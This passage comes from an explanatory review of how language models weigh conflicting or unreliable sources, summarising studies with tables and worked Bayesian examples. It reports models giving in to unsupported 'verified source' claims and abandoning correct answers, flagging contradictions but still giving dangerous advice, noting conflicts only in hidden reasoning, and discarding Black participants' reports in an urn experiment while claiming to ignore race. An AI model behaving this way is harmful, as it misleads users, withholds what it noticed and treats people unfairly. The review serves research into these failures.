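| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All seven models could identify which source had been right more often, but only some used this to choose an answer. Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was 0.7 points even in the cases where it had correctly identified the better record. In a related test, reversing the order of two reports in the prompt changed its choices by 44 points.

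The recognition scores cover only an easy comparison. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal. It also recovered both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. A model needs those counts to put a probability on an answer, because a record of 7 out of 8 justifies more confidence than 5 out of 8.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use the records by adding text just before the final question. None of the additions contained new evidence. The figures below are for all 500 cases.

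| Text added | Swap effect in Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The arranged facts and a weighting principle | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the principle, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and it should not let the order of the text determine its answer. The principle doesn't favour either answer.

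Restating the facts helped even though the model had already read them, which suggests that the records had lost most of their influence by the time the model chose an answer. The principle helped more, but it mentions past reliability explicitly, so part of its effect may just be that the models follow instructions. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never rose above 0.6 points with any of these additions. When a trusted record gave the true answer directly, all three models were right every time, with or without the extra text.

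### Changed answers and uncertainty

Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models give a single number, and Zhang and colleagues had them choose between two options. Neither experiment asked for a probability or an interval, so both measured whether a source's reliability changes the model's answer, which is related to but distinct from whether it changes the model's uncertainty.

Consider the binder. One common way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one success and one failure, which gives 8/10 for the better source and 5/10 for the other. If nothing else favours either cabinet, the probability that the better source is right is

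$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

A well-calibrated model would choose that source's cabinet and be 80% confident. GPT-6 Sol's choices are consistent with this, but they would be the same if it were 51% or 99% confident, so a swap effect of 100 points doesn't establish that a model is calibrated. A swap effect of zero also doesn't rule out that the records influenced a model's confidence, which could fall from 90% to 60% while the model chooses cabinet A both times.

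The size of a numerical update is more informative. Suppose a model starts with an estimate whose variance is $v$, and gives a new claim a weight of $k$. With the inverse-variance weighting used for the mailing-list poll,

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k\,(\text{claim} - \text{old estimate}), \qquad \text{new variance} = (1-k)\,v$$

The same weight, $k$, determines how far the estimate moves and how much uncertainty remains. A model that moves its estimate equally far for good and bad outlets is in effect using the same $k$ for both. If its uncertainty comes from the same reasoning, it will be overconfident after a report from a bad outlet, underconfident after a report from a good one, or both.

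A language model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily come from the process that produced its estimate. The model might give the same estimate for both outlets, but with a wider interval for the unreliable one. The source-discernment results make this seem unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

### Cues that are easy to exploit

Models do respond to some features of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two tables about an invented person, organisation or event. The tables disagreed on one fact. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

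$$\text{source preference} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These results may differ from the Learn2Discern results because a model can tell what kind of source it is dealing with from a name like "Civil Registry", but can infer little about a news site's quality from its name.

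Models' stated views on credibility don't always match these preferences. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the stated preference was for the same source but stronger. In 38, it was the opposite of the preference the model showed when it had to settle a disagreement between the sources.

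Repetition can also reverse these preferences. When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's once, every model switched to preferring the social media user, even though both copies came from the same account. Preferences shifted by 30 points on average. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

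Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed 79% of the repetition effect in a comparison between government sources and unattributed text, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

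They also tried adding a third option, "Can't be answered". With two equally plausible tables and no sources, this was a sensible choice, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. Naming the sources had no consistent effect on this probability, which fell from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5-32B, for example, but rose from 46% to 56% in Qwen2.5-14B. A model can also express doubt by dividing its probability evenly between the other two answers, so a low figure isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence.

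A document may also contain an unsupported claim that it is reliable. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a one-sentence note that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer. In seven of eight models, all but Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note changed 45–88% of the correct answers. In all five open-weight models, the note had the least effect when its wording was hedged and the most when it called the source verified.

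Changing a correct answer isn't always unreasonable. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer, there is one serious alternative, and a source that is right 95% of the time supports the alternative. The probability of the alternative becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = 0.89$$

so the model should switch. The trouble is that nothing in the prompt supports a figure like 95%. The word "verified" is evidence of reliability only to the extent that accurate pages use it more often than inaccurate ones, and anyone can put it on a web page.

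Training a model not to give in to its users may not stop it from agreeing with wrong sources. Most models changed their answers less often when a wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert than when the same answer came from a source. Kumar and Chopra also examined the internal activity of several open-weight models and found a pattern that appears when a source endorses an answer, and a similar pattern for users. In three of these models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64–78 points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. They didn't test whether a model without the source pattern could still learn from a correct source, and a model that ignored every source would also do well on their measure.

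**Impossible statistics.** In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source disagrees with the others, and in some versions it supports its figure with a statistic that cannot be right, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from a sample of 2,400. Random error alone would give an interval of about ±1.7 points, so the reported interval is more than 50 times too narrow.

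When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the error at least 95% of the time. The models also criticised all the valid claims, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Some errors were harder to identify. In a marketing example, the source reported a p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) lower than its study design could produce, and the best model noticed this only 23% of the time.

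In the message thread, the impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley measured influence as

$$\frac{\text{model estimate} - \text{average of the others}}{\text{dissenting figure} - \text{average of the others}}$$

A value of 0 means the model follows the majority, and 1 means it follows the dissenter. Adding valid statistics to a description of the dissenter's method increased the dissenter's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it by about 74% as much.

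In one thread, the other sources averaged about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49% with an interval of 48.97–49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave a final estimate of 52–55%, which puts the analyst's influence at 0.82 to 0.91. Across the customer-retention threads, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval 29% of the time and still endorsed the source in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned it 15% of the time and endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

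Most of the time the models didn't mention the flaw, though they could find it when they had nothing else to read. This differs from the binder cases, where separate questions about the track records got the right answer from the same long prompt. Pradhan and Goley found a possible reason inside two open-weight models. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could distinguish valid from impossible statistics when the claim appeared alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance). In the thread, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models may not check the numbers at all when they have several sources to combine.

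Telling the models to check the statistics had mixed results. The most specific prompt listed the exact errors to look for, which no ordinary user would know in advance. It lowered the dissenter's influence on Sonnet 4.5 by 0.45 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.30 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, where the reductions were 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. For Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, however, the prompt slightly increased the dissenter's influence when the statistics were impossible.

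### Discounting people by description

Developers have a strong reason to be careful about encouraging models to discount sources more freely, even though these results might suggest doing so. In an experiment in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), some models discounted people because of their race.

The experiment is a guessing game with two urns. Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, that 30% of those in the blue urn are, and that each urn is equally likely to be in use. If the model sees a red chip itself, the probability of the red urn rises from 50% to 70%. Another participant then draws a chip and reports that it is red, but the model can't see it. If that participant tells the truth 80% of the time, the chance of a red report is

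$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

with the red urn and 0.38 with the blue one. The report alone would therefore raise the probability from 50% to 62%. If the participant's reliability were 50%, a red report would be equally likely with either urn, and the model should ignore it.

The participants in the game told the truth 80% of the time, but the researchers didn't reveal this. They asked the models to state how reliable the participant was, and varied only the description of that person. The models often answered exactly 0.5, which means discarding the participant's report. The table shows how often they did this, out of 150 sessions for each group.

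| Model and reasoning effort | Described as Black | Described as white |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna, high | 46% | 9% |
| gpt-5.6-luna, low | 34% | 13% |
| gpt-5.6-terra, high | 30% | 33% |
| gpt-5.6-terra, low | 35% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5, high or low | 0% | 0% |

The largest gap, 46% against 9%, occurred in one OpenAI model at one setting. The other OpenAI model discarded reports from white participants more often. Haiku and Sonnet showed no statistically significant gap in the main comparison, which also varied the participants' gender and status. Opus never discarded a report. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety layer often blocked the request before the model could answer. In the main comparison, it did so in 66% of sessions with a Black participant and 41% with a white one.

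When gpt-5.6-luna at high effort gave some other number, it assigned slightly more trust to Black participants, averaging 0.85 against 0.81. Those sessions alone would suggest that the model slightly favoured them. With the discarded reports included, the average was lower for Black participants, at 0.69 against 0.78.

The most common justification was that the model had no track record for the participant. That was true, but it doesn't imply a reliability of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, because someone who knows nothing about a particular person can still assume they are about as truthful as people usually are. In one session, Opus 5 also noted that it had no track record for the participant, but it estimated their reliability at 0.9.

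Answering 0.5 is the most extreme form of discounting, but it can easily pass for caution or even fairness. In one session, gpt-5.6-luna wrote that it wasn't adjusting for the participant's race, gender or profession, and then discarded what he had reported. Race has no connection with the colour of a chip, and nothing in the game linked it to honesty. Joining a campaign group's mailing list, by contrast, is connected to the opinion that the poll measures.

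Two obvious instructions backfired with gpt-5.6-luna, making it discard more reports. At low effort, warning the model that the participant's reports were not always accurate raised the discard rate from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant led it to discard 63–93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

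Telling the model whether each report had been true worked better. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds with the same participant and scored each stated reliability with a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score. Scoring alone backfired, as gpt-5.6-luna at low effort discarded nearly every report in the first round and stayed at 0.5 throughout. When the researchers also revealed after each round whether the report had been true, its estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true 0.8. In four of the five configurations they tested this way, the gap between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

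A system that answers questions from web pages rarely receives feedback on whether a page was right, but developers can provide it during training by using questions whose answers they already know.

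## Sources that contradict one another

A model can detect that two pages disagree by comparing them, without a track record for either. Pages disagree for different reasons, some of which are no cause for doubt, so more conflict between sources should not always make the model less confident.

### Why sources disagree

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements by type, because a good answer looks different for each. Its test set has 458 queries, each with about nine Google results and a label from expert annotators. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts:

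| What the annotators found | Queries |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that can all be correct | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Some pages out of date | 62 |
| Some pages simply wrong | 5 |

The queries came from older test sets, some of which focus on questions whose answers depend on place or time, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary searches. Still, plain error explained very few of these conflicts. A section below covers age, and the other causes affect confidence as follows.

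The prior probability that the council would double the congestion charge was 10%, and a yes from an even-handed local paper raised it to 31%. If a second, equally reliable paper says no, the two reports cancel and the probability returns to 10%, so moving it to 50% would be an error.

Numerical estimates need more care. Suppose two surveys put support for the charge at 50% and 62%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Weighting by inverse variance gives 56% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. It would give the same result if both surveys had found 56%, because it assumes the stated errors are correct. But surveys with errors that small would differ by 12 points or more only about once in 200 times, so at least one is probably biased. Physicists often handle this by increasing the surveys' standard deviations until the disagreement is about as large as chance would produce. Here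 that raises the combined standard deviation to 6.0 points and widens the 90% interval from about ±3.5 points to ±10.

Sources can seem to contradict one another when the question is ambiguous. For example, one page may give the daily charge as £8 and another as £12 because the first is about cars and the second about vans. The model can state both figures confidently, and should say which vehicle each applies to. If it has to give a single figure, its uncertainty is about what the user meant, and more searching won't reduce it.

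**Expert disagreement.** *DRAGged into Conflicts* gives the example of whether fasting is good for people with diabetes. When research hasn't settled a factual question like this, the model should have low confidence and base its probability on the strength of the studies on each side. No outcome can show who is right about whether a congestion charge is fair, so on a question like that the model should describe the positions rather than put a probability on one of them.

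*Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause of conflict between retrieved text and a model's stored knowledge. If the facts haven't changed, the model should treat the retrieved text like any other report and apply Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is 90% sure of a yes/no answer and a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts it, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 69%.

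Telling these kinds of conflict apart can make answers more accurate. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks the most credible source for factual conflicts, gives priority to the latest source when the dates differ, and presents all sides of a conflict of opinion. Without the step that identifies the type of conflict, the system treated every conflict as factual, and correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. Conflicts of opinion were the hardest to identify.

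### A strong study and a weak web page

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that a supplement doesn't prevent colds, and a blog that sells the supplement says it does. The model starts with a 50% probability that the supplement is useless. A trial like this finds no benefit for 90% of useless supplements and 5% of those that work, so the probability rises to 94.7%. The blog would always say that a working supplement works, and would say the same of a useless one 90% of the time, so its claim lowers the probability to 94.2%.

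Although the two sources contradict each other, confidence should barely move. With one source on each side, a rule that counted disagreements might put confidence near 50%.

In this example the more respectable source also has the stronger evidence, but an anonymous forum user can link to a large trial, and a health agency can cite a small pilot study. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varies the source and the strength of the evidence separately in its experiments on health claims. The sources range from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence ranges from a small pilot to a multi-site trial.

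### Early evidence that contradiction hardly registers

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) ran an early test of whether contradiction lowers a model's confidence. They gave a question-answering model 100 Wikipedia passages per question and kept only the questions it answered correctly. In some of the passages that contained the correct answer, they replaced it with another name, date or number. For example, they might change the year the Buffalo Bills won their division from 1995 to 1936. The table shows how often the model's confidence in the correct answer fell, on two standard sets of questions.

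| Share of supporting passages altered | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 52% | 74% |

On Natural Questions, confidence fell about half the time, both when a quarter of the passages disagreed and when no passage still supported the original answer. If confidence had followed the evidence, it would have fallen in nearly every case. These figures only count how often confidence fell, so they can't show whether the drops got larger as support for the answer shrank.

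The model seems to have ignored most of what it retrieved. When the researchers altered every supporting passage except the three it attended to most, it still gave the original answer about 69% of the time on Natural Questions. When they altered a random half, it preferred the original answer by 52% to 25%, which suggests that stored knowledge decided the answer when the passages were evenly split.

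Chen and colleagues proposed recalibrating for conflict by training a separate classifier to decide whether the model should answer, using examples where it should abstain because the passages disagreed. The classifier worked on the kind of conflict it was trained on but transferred badly to others. When trained on swapped names, it scored 98.6% on new swapped names, but 13.6% on conflicts that came from ambiguous questions and 28.6% on conflicts between an older and a newer Wikipedia. Training on ambiguous questions transferred better, with 79.8% on the two Wikipedias, though only 42.2% on swapped names. Training on one artificial type of contradiction may therefore teach a model to detect the artificial edits rather than contradictions in general.

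### The same health question with five sets of evidence

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured calibration under conflict in more recent models. They used HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions. Each question comes with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions, and the researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for yes and no. These are the averages over the six models:

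| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

When given only the incorrect page, the models were right less than half the time, but their average confidence was about 88%. Their AUROC was just under 0.5, so their confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed, since its instruction to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge" gave the models a reason to follow the page even if they could have answered correctly without it.

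Contradiction between the pages had a small effect on confidence. Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowered average confidence by 5 or 6 points and accuracy by 9 or 20 points, depending on the order. Adding the correct page to the incorrect one raised accuracy by 29 or 40 points but changed average confidence by less than a point.

Swapping the order of the two pages changed 11.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, the smallest share among the six models, and 25.2% of Phi-4's, the largest. All six models did better when the correct page came first, by 11 points on average, though the gap for Qwen3.5-9B was only 2 points and could be due to chance.

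One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The page labelled correct says that regular workouts can raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides. The other says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart. Qwen3-8B answered yes when the page labelled correct came first and no when the other did, with almost complete certainty both times. The pages hardly contradict each other, since they differ mostly over the word "directly", so this may be ambiguity rather than error. Still, a model that gives opposite answers to the same evidence can be right only half the time. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities would reveal this, but would require a second request.

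**The abstention score.** Han and colleagues also tried to predict which answers a system should withhold. They trained a classifier to estimate $r$, the probability that an answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The classifier uses the model's confidence and related measures, along with vectors representing the question and the pages. The score combines $r$ with the model's confidence $c$:

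$$s = (1-\alpha)\,c - \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.70 scores 0.125. Another with a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10 scores 0.35, so the system prefers the less confident answer. It gives its highest-scoring answers and abstains on the rest. Compared with ranking by confidence alone, the score raised accuracy on the questions answered by these amounts:

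| Share of questions answered | Incorrect page only | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 20.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 25% | 33.4 points | 14.4 points |

With only the incorrect page, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 64% of the quarter of questions it answered, against 30% with confidence alone.

These gains probably overstate what a working system could achieve, because Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition. In the incorrect-page condition every page is wrong, so a classifier can do well by marking answers that agree with the page as likely errors, but in real use the condition is unknown. The researchers also trained a classifier on large drops in confidence, compared with when the model saw only the correct page, instead of on known errors. It was worse at finding errors than the model's own confidence, with an AUROC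 of 0.581 against 0.655 when the incorrect page came first.

### Departures from Bayesian updating

Under Bayes' rule, supporting evidence should raise confidence in an answer, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two models that are now old, followed these rules.

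Supporting evidence raised the models' confidence. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence went from 92.5% with no evidence to 98.6% with a correct explanation. When the researchers added contradictory versions of half the explanation's sentences, it was still 97.7%. Accuracy also hardly changed, going from 91.5% to 90.5%. The model could apparently identify which sentences were true, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

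The failures were clearer with other kinds of text. An explanation that belonged to a different science question should have left GPT-3.5's confidence unchanged, but it lowered confidence from 85% to 71% and accuracy from 67% to 53%. Text from an unrelated field had a smaller effect. On maths word problems, wrong working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, although only 2% of its answers were then right.

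### Noticing a contradiction and answering anyway

A model may point out a contradiction and then give the same firm advice it would have given otherwise. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, using four-turn conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. Each turn adds retrieved documents, some of them misleading. The user asks the model to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and to make a recommendation in the fourth.

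Human annotators labelled 450 pairs of replies. Each of the four main models made dangerous recommendations about equally often whether or not it had acknowledged the contradiction one turn earlier, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points. A typical failure is "I note the conflicting evidence; however, I recommend...". Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it was allowed to express uncertainty reduced dangerous recommendations from 15% to 8%, but no prompt helped Llama-3-8B, according to the automated ratings.

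The automated judges' ratings are unreliable. They found danger two to four times as often as people did, partly because they mistook discussions of risk for bad advice. The human labels support the main finding, but they cover small models' outputs, and a dangerous recommendation isn't quite the same as an overconfident one.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for newer models in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents supporting a wrong answer to questions the models could reliably answer on their own. The models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their replies, but every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it did.

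The two findings are compatible. Luo and colleagues compared a warning with the choice made in the same reply, and a model is likely to both flag and reject a document with an obvious mistake, so the warning may only show that the case was easy. When the researchers moved from multiple-choice questions to realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The most common failure was to adopt the false claim without comment. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so some users would never be told about it.

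### Calculating uncertainty from disagreement

If models don't reliably act on a contradiction, a separate program can measure it for them. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, do this with belief functions, in which a doubtful witness leaves some belief uncommitted. Their system works as follows:

1. A small language model reads each of five retrieved passages separately. It extracts the answer that the passage supports and gives it an evidence score $e$, which is close to zero if the passage is irrelevant.
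2. The system merges different wordings of the same answer, which leaves $M$ candidate answers.
3. It converts the scores for each passage into a belief in each answer, $b_j = e_j/S$, and an uncommitted belief, $u = M/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the scores plus $M$.
4. It combines the first two passages, then combines the result with the third, and so on.
5. The uncommitted belief left at the end, $U$, determines the type of reply. Below 0.35 the model answers directly, from 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it abstains.

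Suppose one passage supports yes with a score of 8 and another supports no with a score of 6. There are two candidate answers, so the first passage gives a belief of 8/10 = 0.80 in yes and leaves 0.20 uncommitted. The second gives 6/8 = 0.75 to no and leaves 0.25. Step 4 multiplies these together:

- **Conflict:** $K = 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$
- **Support for yes:** $0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$
- **Support for no:** $0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.15$
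- **Neither passage commits:** $h = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$

The classic rule for combining belief functions, named after Arthur Dempster, discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. That gives 0.50 for yes and leaves only 0.125 uncommitted, even though the passages disagree strongly. Hossain and colleagues instead move a share $\lambda$ of the conflict, by default 0.6, into the uncommitted part:

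$$U = h + \lambda K = 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.41$$

The remaining 0.59 is split between yes and no in the ratio 0.20 to 0.15, giving 0.34 for yes and 0.25 for no. Because $U$ is above 0.35, the model explains the disagreement. If both passages had supported yes, $U$ would have been 0.05.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions from the CRAG benchmark that have ambiguous or contradictory evidence. They compared it with plain retrieval and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the retrieved passages but not whether they agree.

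| | Plain retrieval | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a false or unsupported statement | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts handled openly | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Abstentions | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| ECE | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.122 |

Dempster's original rule gave an ECE of 0.195 in the same system, so keeping the conflict seems to matter. But much of the drop in false statements may come from answering less often. If none of the abstentions contained a false statement, the error rate among the remaining replies was 57% for EvidentialRAG and 60% for Corrective RAG. However, EvidentialRAG abstained on only 5.2% of multi-step questions without contradictions.

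The system has no measure of source reliability, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, which matters when weak sources contradict a strong study. Suppose a trial supports one answer with a belief of 0.90, and four blogs each support the opposite answer with a belief of 0.30. If the trial comes first, the published formulas give the trial's answer 0.347 and the blogs' answer 0.352, with $U$ at 0.30, so the system would give the blogs' answer directly. If the trial comes last, its answer wins by 0.42 to 0.15, with $U$ at 0.43. Dempster's rule favours the trial's answer in either order, by 0.68 to 0.24. The new rule handles a clash between two strong sources better than Dempster's rule does, but it can let a series of weak objections outweigh a strong source, and it has its own order effect.

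### Manufactured doubt

Anyone who can publish web pages can take advantage of a model that becomes less certain whenever its sources disagree. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and they only needed people to think the question was still open. A model that hedged in response to such a campaign would spread the doubt its organizers wanted.

Search can make this worse. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the retriever fetched low-quality documents 12 times as often as high-quality ones, whatever the mix in the collection. They attribute this to the low-quality documents' simple, confident wording, which is closer to the wording of users' questions. The number of pages on each side in a prompt may therefore depend more on how the pages are written than on what the evidence supports.

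A model's confidence should depend on the quality of the evidence on each side, not on the number of sources. If sellers of a supplement would say it works whether or not it does, their pages should not change the probability that it works, however many there are. A small error in judging this can grow large when the model counts many pages separately. Suppose the model thinks a seller would always praise a supplement that works, but would praise a useless one only 90% of the time. One seller's blog lowers the probability that the supplement is useless from 94.7% to 94.2%. Thirty blogs lower it to 43% if the model treats them as independent. But the sellers share a motive, so the thirtieth blog adds almost nothing to the first.

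ConflictRAG rates each source on five criteria. One is consistency with the other documents, which Wang and colleagues warn may favour an incorrect majority. Removing this criterion made the system only 2.1 points less accurate at choosing the right source, which seems an acceptable loss for a system that faces organised campaigns.

Some evidence suggests that models resist doubt when it comes from the user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) looked for false balance, or presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as similarly credible, and found that models didn't resort to it when users were sceptical about climate science. But this doesn't show that they would resist thirty sceptical web pages, and Kumar and Chopra found that most models gave in to a wrong source more readily than to a wrong user.

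Judging evidence by its quality also keeps a model from dismissing credible dissenting evidence. If a second trial as good as the first found that the supplement does prevent colds, the probability that it is useless should fall from 94.7% to 65%, even if only one obscure page reported the result.

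## Many reports from one origin

Agreement among several sources usually makes a claim more likely, but less so if the sources are related. If two news sites quote the same consultancy's figure of 56% support for a congestion charge, a model that treats them as separate surveys will be too sure that support is close to 56%.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose $k$ reports estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance $v$, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the reports then has an error variance of

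$$\frac{v\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent reports would have an error variance of $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed how correlation between normally distributed errors reduces the information that multiple sources provide. Ten reports with an error correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent ones.

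| Error correlation | 2 reports | 10 reports | Any number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | at most 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reports give less information than two independent ones. The same limit kept a larger mailing-list poll from becoming much more accurate.

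If a model treats the ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 as independent, its intervals will be less than half as wide as they should be. Its 90% intervals will contain the truth only about 52% of the time.

### Copies, summaries and separate observations

The correlation depends on how the reports are related.

Exact copies of a report have a correlation of 1, so any number of them provides only as much evidence as one report. But if an outlet checks the figure before reprinting it, the check adds new evidence.

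Summaries of one report share the report's error, and each writer may also misread it differently. Suppose the consultancy's figure has an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each journalist's misreading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two summaries is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64, so five summaries carry as much information as about 1.4 independent ones. Averaging the five reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 4.2, but no number of summaries can bring it below 4. Comparing summaries can reveal a journalist's misreading, but not an error in the consultancy's figure.

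**Separate observations with a shared bias** contain new data. Two polling firms might interview different people but recruit them all through the same website. The formula still applies, with the website's bias as the shared error. Comparing the firms' reports for similar text wouldn't reveal the connection, because neither firm copied anything.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested the second case with a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's revenue from three figures. The memos were slightly wrong about the revenue. When Bara combined the model's estimates as if they were independent, 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading of a memo, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings. Allowing for the shared memo kept this figure at 85% or higher. It still fell short of 95% because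 the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, the intervals from both methods contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

The text of two reports may not show whether they are independent. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time, both say yes, and the prior is 50%. If one copied the other, the probability of yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is

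$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.845$$

Bara proves that any rule that uses only the text must be off by at least 7 points in one of these two cases. A model can still answer sensibly if it has a rough estimate of how common copying is. If copying and independence are equally likely beforehand, the probability is 75%. This is below the midpoint of 77% because copies always agree, while independent sources sometimes don't, so agreement is some evidence of copying.

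Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since their sample would have missed many copies. Among the 150 matching pairs they labelled, the most common causes of copying were news-agency stories (52 pairs), shared ownership (40) and syndication (22). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

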